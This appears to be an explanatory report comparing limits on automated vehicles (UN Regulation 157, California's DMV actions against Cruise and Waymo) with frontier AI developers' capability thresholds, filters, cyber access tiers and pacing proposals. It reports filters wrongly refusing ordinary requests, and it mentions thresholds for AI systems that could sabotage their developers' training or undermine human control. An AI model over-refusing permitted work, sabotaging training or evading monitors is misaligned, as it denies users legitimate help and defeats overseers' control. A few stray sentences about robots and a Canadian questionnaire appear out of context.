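UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods while the driver does something else. The first version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), took effect in January 2021, applied only to passenger cars and capped their speed at 60 km/h. *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes a system under that version as primarily a traffic jam assistant. The version that took effect in January 2023, the United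 Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), sets the cap at 130 km/h and also covers buses and trucks.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, the Swiss expert opposed the higher cap when a UN working group discussed it in 2020, because Switzerland was reviewing its traffic rules on the basis of a 60 km/h cap. Experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it either. The final text permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the vehicle can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

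A driver can switch the system on only while in the seat, belted and able to take over. The system must have passed its self-check, its data recorder must be working, and the weather must be suitable. The road must ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car must normally ask the driver to take over.

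A particular car's top speed may be lower than the cap. The manufacturer declares that speed based on how far ahead the sensors can reliably detect something, and the system must slow down further for tight bends or bad weather. The 2021 version required a detection range of at least 46 m. A car at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) needs 27.8 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², the hardest braking that does not count as an emergency manoeuvre. That leaves about 18 m, or 1.1 seconds, to react. At 130 km/h, the same braking takes 130 m. If fog shortened the sensors' range to 46 m, a car that can normally drive at 130 km/h would have to slow to about 60 km/h to leave the same 1.1 seconds.

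### The gap to the vehicle in front

Up to 60 km/h, the regulation fixes the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead with a formula:

d<sub>min</sub> = v × t<sub>front</sub>

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second and t<sub>front</sub> is a time gap in seconds, which grows with speed:

| Speed | Time gap, cars and vans | Distance, cars and vans | Time gap, buses and larger trucks | Distance, buses and larger trucks |
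|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 1.2 s | 2.4 m |
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 1.4 s | 3.9 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 1.6 s | 8.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 m | 1.8 s | 15.0 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 2.0 s | 22.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 2.2 s | 30.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 2.4 s | 40.0 m |

For speeds between the rows, the time gap comes from linear interpolation. A car at 45 km/h travels at 12.5 m/s and its time gap is halfway between 1.4 and 1.5 seconds, so it must stay at least 12.5 × 1.45 = 18.1 m behind. Because the time gap rises with speed, doubling the speed from 30 to 60 km/h increases the required distance about two and a half times.

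The 26.7 m gap at 60 km/h is slightly less than the 27.8 m the car needs to stop with ordinary braking. That can be enough because the vehicle in front also needs room to stop. The protective distance for robots, however, has to allow for a person who keeps walking towards the arm. The car must also avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. If another driver cuts in and shortens the gap, the car must restore it at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency.

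The table of following distances only covers speeds up to 60 km/h. Above that, the car must follow the distance rules of the country it is in. The 2023 version more than doubled the permitted speed but set no following distance of its own for the higher speeds.

### Ten seconds to take over

When the system reaches the edge of its domain, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take control. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a storm, the request must come as soon as the system detects it. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request.

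A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 m in ten seconds and then needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s², the braking limit the regulation sets as a target for this manoeuvre. It would therefore have to issue the request at least 524 m before the end of the motorway if it did not slow down while waiting. At 60 km/h the same sequence takes about 200 m.

Unexpected events are harder to handle. If the sensors first detect a blocked lane from 200 m away, a car at 130 km/h would reach it in five and a half seconds, well before the driver's time to take over is up. The system must therefore keep driving during the takeover request and be able to stop behind a blocked lane without the driver's help.

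The regulation also includes rules to keep the driver ready to take over. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning and must ask the driver to take over no later than 15 seconds after the warning starts. Films and other entertainment on the car's own screens must stop when the request begins. These checks can show that the driver is awake, but a driver who has been watching a film may still need longer than ten seconds to understand the traffic.

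During the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach. A car that can't change lanes stops in its own lane. That may be tolerable in a traffic jam, but on an open motorway other drivers could run into the car, so faster systems must be able to reach the hard shoulder. Afterwards the system switches off, and nobody can reactivate it until the engine is restarted.

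A crash in California shows how a fallback can fail. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car that hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The shutdown left nothing in control of the moving car. It happened after a diagnostic check, meant to make the car safer, apparently mistook a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location.

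The other incident was a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic lights went out and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the road. Because the cars run the same software, a whole fleet can stop at the same time and block streets that fire engines need. California now requires companies to report such stops, including how long each lasted, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stopped at once.

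### From numbers to a safety case

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, went beyond lane keeping and adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems. It is Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and covers cars, buses and trucks. A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, is for countries in a separate UN vehicle agreement from 1998. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that those countries put such a text into effect through their own rule-making, so adoption at the UN doesn't by itself allow driverless cars on their roads.

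The standard for performance is a comparison with a person. In the January draft, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises, a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Most of what a manufacturer has to do to prove this is procedural:

- It must run a safety management system, meaning a set of company processes for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and controlling changes. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must examine this system and that it must cover the vehicle's whole life.
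- It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
- It must write a safety case for the vehicle.
- It must monitor vehicles in use and report on their safety.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley likewise contrasts the approach with explicit performance metrics.

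A safety case breaks the broad claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims that a reviewer can check. A company might claim that its car will not endanger road workers. It would then have to show that the car detects cones and signs from far enough away, that it slows down or changes lanes in response, and that it stops safely if its sensors give conflicting readings. The evidence for the first point might be tests in 10,000 simulated lane closures and 500 real ones. A reviewer could ask whether the simulations included closures at night, or cones that a truck had knocked over. A good reviewer may find a gap that no standard test would have revealed. But a safety case can look complete even though it omits a hazard the company never thought of.

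Regulators have a good reason to rely less on fixed numerical limits as systems become more general. A lane-keeping car on a motorway does only a few things, and a table with seven rows can govern one of the most important. In a city, the same regulator would need numbers for cyclists, double-parked vans, children near a school and a police officer's hand signals, and for combinations of these. A fixed limit can also be too strict for some designs, since a vehicle with better brakes or longer-range sensors could safely do more.

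The 2021 version of Regulation 157 required a car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, at any speed the system could use, which then meant up to 60 km/h. The 2023 version keeps that requirement up to 60 km/h, but at higher speeds it requires only that the car "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". For situations that neither version specifies, both compare the car with a competent and careful driver.

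Safety cases make compliance harder for outsiders to check. Two engineers measuring whether a car keeps 26.7 m behind the one in front should get the same answer, but two experts could read the same safety case and disagree, and both depend on the manufacturer's evidence. The shift to safety cases may also affect systems that already have numerical limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a proposed exemption from Regulation 157 for a lane-keeping system already approved under the new regulation. The same motorway feature could then reach the road without having to meet the table of following distances. Regulators could instead keep numerical limits for behaviour they know how to measure and use safety cases for the rest.

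### Limits on a fleet

The rules so far work inside each vehicle. A regulator can also restrict a whole fleet from outside, and the two kinds of limit fail in different ways:

| | A limit the vehicle enforces on itself | A limit a regulator imposes on a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Stay 26.7 m behind the car in front at 60 km/h | Keep off all freeways in the state |
| Trigger | A sensor reading or a position on a map | Incidents, company reports and officials' judgment |
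| Time to take effect | Usually a fraction of a second | Usually days or weeks |
| Main weakness | It fails when the vehicle misreads its surroundings | It stops safe trips along with dangerous ones |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, learned the value of fleet limits from its experience with Cruise. In August 2023 another state agency allowed Cruise to expand its robotaxi business in San Francisco to all hours. According to the California State Assembly, within days Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's rules only allowed it to suspend or revoke a permit, which it considered too drastic, so it got Cruise to agree to run half as many cars.

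Halving the fleet would halve the number of incidents if each car caused them as often as before, but it did not make any individual car safer. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. It should have stayed still, which was the right fallback state while a person was in danger. A robot that restarts with someone still beside it would make a similar error.

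Later that month, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging began. The DMV relies on companies' own information to decide what their cars may do, so a smaller fleet would not have solved that problem. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service.

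### What California may now restrict

California's DMV can now impose limits short of suspension. Its announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (28 April 2026), lists restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV may also limit road types and hours, or require a person in the vehicle under certain conditions.

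California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the procedure for imposing restrictions. The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it may act at once if, for example, a company has misrepresented safety information or its vehicles pose an "imminent hazard". The company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies. The rules set no threshold, such as a number of incidents per million miles, at which a hazard becomes imminent. The DMV can therefore act on an unfamiliar danger, but a company can't tell in advance how many mistakes its vehicles can make before the DMV steps in.

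Companies must also limit their own vehicles. To get a permit, a manufacturer must state the operational design domain, certify that the vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside it, and describe how a vehicle will react if it ends up outside it anyway. The manufacturer must also submit a description of its safety case and, for ordinary passenger vehicles, certify 50,000 miles of testing on public roads. A later application to change the vehicles' operating parameters requires an updated safety case and at least another 25,000 test miles.

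Another new power, which works much faster, lets local emergency officials close an area (for example, around a fire) by sending companies an electronic message. Each company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This limit can change almost as quickly as the risk does, though a person still has to notice the danger and send the message.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

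The DMV used its power to restrict roads in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The problem was roadworks, and it had begun in the spring:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo records one incident in Phoenix, then five more eight days later |
| 18 May | Seven Waymo cars enter active construction lanes on Bay Area freeways; Waymo pauses freeway rides |
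| 17 June | Waymo files a recall with the federal road safety agency, covering 3,871 driving systems |
| Late July | Freeway rides resume after software updates |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 |
| 6 November | A car appears to try to get past police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Highway 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV's order takes effect |

According to the recall filing, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), Waymo's software could miss a work zone, or prioritise another hazard, and continue through at freeway speed. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV wants Waymo to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles "within their operational design domain". The cars were therefore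 supposed to be able to handle freeway roadworks, but they misjudged what was in front of them. A fallback state offers little protection against such misjudgements, just as it offers little when a robot's sensors miss a worker.

The DMV's order replaced a limit that depended on what the car detects with one that depends on a map. A car is much less likely to be wrong about whether it is on a freeway than to miss a row of cones. However, the order also prevents Waymo from making freeway trips that would have gone safely, and some passengers face longer journeys.

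In its defence, Waymo says the recent encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company also cites a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. If that figure held on freeways, the order could cause harm by sending passengers back to human drivers. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, and the company began offering public freeway rides only in November 2025, so it is weak evidence of safety on freeways and even weaker evidence of safety around roadworks. The people most at risk there are construction workers, who never chose to ride in the cars. The absence of injuries is also weak evidence after so few incidents, since a car that drives into a closure at speed may miss everyone several times before it hits somebody.

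The restriction was narrow. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets across its markets, and it can test on freeways with trained staff in the car. Under the rules that applied to Cruise, the DMV would have had to choose between suspending the whole service and asking Waymo to reduce it voluntarily. Waymo also voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

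The order's timing was less impressive, since it came six days after the cars entered the closure on Route 101 and almost six months after the similar incidents in May. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions", so the first fixes had not been enough, though they may have helped. Nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly between July and November, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate of mistakes fell.

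The DMV's rules don't set an acceptable failure rate, which will also matter when Waymo asks to return. If Waymo showed that its updated cars had passed 3,000 closures without a mistake, that would support a failure rate below about one in 1,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. At a rate just under that limit, a fleet that met 100 closures a day could still drive into one about every ten days.

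## Frontier AI developers: capability thresholds and restricted release

California could order Waymo off the freeways because freeways are a defined set of roads. A general-purpose AI model's uses cannot be separated by location, since the same model may help one person repair a spreadsheet and another look for weaknesses in a power grid. The companies that build the most capable models therefore base their limits on what a model can do. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards apply once its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. These policies began as voluntary promises, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

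### From a test result to a safeguard

A developer's framework starts by defining a capability that would make severe harm much easier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

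The developer then tests its models for that capability, often using a version without the usual refusals, to learn what somebody could get from the model if the safeguards failed. This is close to a measure of inherent risk. If the result reaches the threshold, or comes too close for the developer to rule it out, the developer applies the safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief with a copy could run it without any filters. These security measures are mostly procedural requirements, such as having two employees approve access to the weights, and ordinary users never notice them. Other safeguards are behavioural limits, which restrict what the product will do or who may use it.

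Capabilities are hard to measure because poor testing can make a model fail at tasks it is able to do. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of updates to the policy that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. These techniques can make a large difference. For example, a model that solves a task in 20 percent of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time.

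### Three frameworks

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. The first concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for instance by manipulating how the company trains their successors. The fourth concerns automated research and applies if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

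Doubling here means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), so doubling would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. The July version adds that steady progress does not count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises behavioural limits in the form of filters that block dangerous help, with exemptions for trusted users. Its own commitments on sabotage and automated research are mostly procedural, and include a public risk report every three to six months, logs of all critical AI development work and tests of the model's tendencies. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

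OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability also requires them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that a High rating for self-improvement triggers only security controls, while High ratings in the other two categories also trigger safeguards against misuse.

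The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The framework also takes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Early-warning tests have alert levels set below the thresholds to give the company time to prepare. If a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, a company body must approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument of the kind that makers of driverless vehicles now have to write.

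| Developer | Main procedural requirements | Main behavioural limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability tests, risk reports, security controls, sign-off by the chief executive and a responsible officer | Filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users |
| OpenAI | Capability tests, review by an internal safety group, security controls | Refusals, filters and account restrictions for biological, chemical and cyber misuse |
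| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests, security controls, approval of a safety case | Whatever restrictions the safety case relies on, such as refusals and filters |

The frameworks leave most details of the limits unspecified. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls required at each level. The company now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. Vehicle regulators made the same change when they replaced a table of following distances with safety cases, which had the same drawback of leaving details unspecified.

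### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic calls its packages of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used that level.

Part of the evidence came from a trial described in the model's system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with it. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63 percent, about two and a half times as much. The groups were small, and the system card gives a margin of 13 percentage points for both averages. If both were wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 against 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 against 12). Someone with a good written plan would also still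 have to succeed in a laboratory to produce a weapon.

Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had been able to do for earlier models, but it did not conclude that the model had crossed it. This was enough to require stricter safeguards, because since 2024 Anthropic's policy had required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Canada's questionnaire treats unknown answers about risk in the opposite way. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, raised the average score to 42 percent and stayed at ASL-2.

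The main behavioural limit was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read the user's messages and Claude's answers. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 describe a classifier that updates its score with each token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer halfway through. Slower, more thorough checks run afterwards, and staff retrain the classifiers when somebody finds a gap.

After the change, users could no longer get sustained help with the steps of making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They could still ask how vaccines work, revise for a chemistry exam or discuss the history of gas warfare. Anthropic said the filters would often block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent, although it was not trying to block these. Researchers with a legitimate need could seek an exemption.

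Filters like these also stop some harmless conversations. In Anthropic's tests of a prototype, published early in 2025, refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. For a service with a million conversations a day, that would mean 3,800 more refusals, presumably nearly all affecting people with no interest in weapons. The prototype also needed about 24 percent more computing power.

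ASL-3 also brought more than 100 security controls, many of them procedural. One technical control capped how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and the cap were 10 megabytes a second (both invented figures), copying them out would take almost 28 hours, which would give security staff a chance to notice.

Tests before launch set the model's tier, which stayed the same in every conversation, but the filters assessed each conversation as it happened. A high-tier model therefore answered low-risk questions normally. The fallback was also simple, because a chatbot that stops answering a question about pathogens usually does little harm, much like a robot arm that stops moving.

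### When attackers and defenders ask for the same thing

Filters suit biological weapons because very few people need detailed help with them. In cybersecurity, a hospital's engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find exploitable flaws in the same login software. If the model refuses both, the engineer can't repair the flaws, and the criminal may find them some other way.

OpenAI met this problem in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it was the first to treat as High in cybersecurity. As with ASL-3, this was a precaution, since the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. It introduced a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, under which the limit depends on who is asking:

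| User | What changes |
|---|---|
| Anyone with an ordinary account | Normal programming help; requests that look risky may go to an older, less capable model |
| A person who has verified their identity | Fewer interruptions during defensive security work |
| A company with trusted access | The same for its whole team |
| Invited security researchers | Possible access to more capable or more permissive models |

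Stealing data, building malware and testing systems without permission remain forbidden to everyone. Switching to an older model is an unusual fallback because the user still gets an answer, but from a system that could do less damage. The scheme's weakness is that checking a user's identity reveals little about what they intend. Somebody could also take over a trusted account.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its skill at finding software flaws. It gave access only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software. This was one of the strictest limits any developer has placed on a model, but the company said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it. Version 3.4 of the policy still has no threshold for cyber capability.

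OpenAI reached its higher threshold that summer. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work and slowed the model down. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first of its kind. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

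OpenAI's 2025 framework left the response to a Critical rating largely unspecified, so the company had to work out the rules when it already had the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August and that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

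### Risk tiers in the EU code of practice

In the EU, the law now backs promises of this kind. Separately from its high-risk tier, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way.

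The code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines its own tiers, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. For cyberattacks, a developer might put a model that finds known flaws in poorly protected websites in tier 1, one that finds new flaws with an expert's help in tier 2, and one that breaks into well-protected systems on its own in tier 3. If its current model is in tier 2, the developer must explain why its safeguards make the risk acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and what it will do when a model approaches tier 3.

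If the remaining risk is not acceptable, the developer must act before going ahead, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model. The code thus requires a procedure, and the behavioural limit depends on its outcome. It doesn't set the level at which cyber capability becomes unacceptable, so two companies could follow it faithfully and set different limits.

The EU code can still change which risks a developer assesses. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law. This framework has risk tiers for all four of the code's risks, including harmful manipulation.

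Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Like California's DMV, the Commission has options between a warning and a complete ban, and has to judge the danger case by case because the law contains no numerical limit.

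### What Anthropic held back in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary restrictions. The essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, report the measures:

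| Measure | What it holds back | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release | Public use of new frontier models | Filters against misuse that meet Anthropic's standard |
| Delay in full internal deployment | Employees' use of one frontier model | Further testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Experimental 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later models | Fourteen days after training |
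| Training delay of at least six weeks | The start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for the next model | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment, in January at the earliest |

The 14-day wait ends on a set date, so an outsider with access to the company's records could easily check that the company observed it. But the wait ends whether or not the tests have found anything. The pause in general release depends on the quality of the filters, which is more closely related to the risk, though Anthropic decides for itself when they are good enough.

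Lotz quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He cautions that the group's model probably understates the effect slightly. The estimate is small because research continues during the delay, and the eventual training run can use what researchers learn.

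According to the same model, waiting periods would do more if developers kept them up:

| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer period rests on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high, and nobody can yet compare such forecasts with an actual delay. Anthropic wanted to use the six-week training delay to make its weights harder to steal and its next model better aligned, meaning more likely to behave as intended. That work could reduce the risk even if the delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities.

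### The legislation Amodei proposed

Amodei also outlined a US law with five parts, three of which are procedural. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or deploy it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic already has such evaluators, including the testing organisation METR.

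The remaining two would restrict models directly. Under the first, a new model with significantly greater capabilities would be barred from helping to improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend this period. The second would slow frontier development as a whole. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei would stop developers from training or deploying a model above a set level of capability until safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal the same day, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

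States could mostly set stricter rules than the federal law, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both provisions but thinks Anthropic's own safety standard is still badly inadequate.

Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because inspectors can measure it. A capability threshold is more directly tied to the danger, but somebody has to judge whether a model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland expects those judgments to be contested, given the state of the science. He still wants the government to be able to block a model, because he thinks leaving the decision to companies would be worse. Amodei is also open to limits on computing power, but prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making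 their models safer.

The White House adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. He argued that the requirements are fixed costs that large developers can absorb, but that they do not work for the many small custom models businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Tests costing $5 million would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue, but would take half the funds of a start-up with $10 million.

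VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. That is a reason to regulate some small models, but it doesn't make the tests cheaper. Thresholds are a better answer to Sacks, because a law that applies only above a stated level of capability would exempt a custom model that sorts invoices. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Sacks's objection still has some force for a small company that adapts a very capable open model. It also has some force when the law is being drafted, because the largest developers have the most expertise to offer and the most to gain.

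### Who sets the thresholds

Critics of the frameworks object that developers choose their own thresholds and can change them as a model approaches them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Xavier summarises it, found that voluntary frameworks vary in scope, thresholds and enforceability. Critics can cite several examples. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional promise. The company has since revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for new biological weapons once. Earlier, in May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases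 a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic replies that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It defends the change on insiders by arguing that the main danger at that level was large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that theft by a few employees would add little to the risk. It also publishes a log of every revision, some of which tightened oversight. Since April 2026, for example, the trust that helps govern the company has been able to request an outside review of a risk report.

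These are fair reasons for correcting a poor definition, and a public log makes it harder for a company to weaken its commitments unnoticed. But neither shows that a company will keep a burdensome promise when it could rewrite it instead. The outside checks are also narrow. Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed externally only if the trust asks, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. An outside auditor checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but does not judge the results.

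Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate, but few governments are ready to do so. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed.

A second criticism is that tests are least informative for models near a threshold, where they matter most. Models far below it fail clearly, but experts can read the results of those near it either way. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in force, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI needed more than three weeks to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating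 for Astra.

When a developer is unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the usual response is to act as if it has, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This works well when an unnecessary safeguard does little harm. An unnecessary filter uses some computing power and causes a few thousand mistaken refusals, and the company can remove it later. An unnecessary halt to training could make a developer lose its place in the market, so it has a much stronger reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic took a middle course with Claude Opus 4.6. It maintained that the model was below the threshold, but still published the report on sabotage risk that it would have had to publish for a model above it.

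## AI agents whose permissions change with measured risk

A frontier developer's threshold applies to a whole model. An organisation that deploys such a model as an AI agent has to make many smaller decisions, such as whether the agent may pay an invoice or delete a file without asking anyone. It can settle these decisions in advance with a fixed list of permissions, or let the permissions change with the estimated risk. Governments have mostly asked for fixed permissions so far, while researchers and a few companies are trying out permissions that change.

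### What governments ask for

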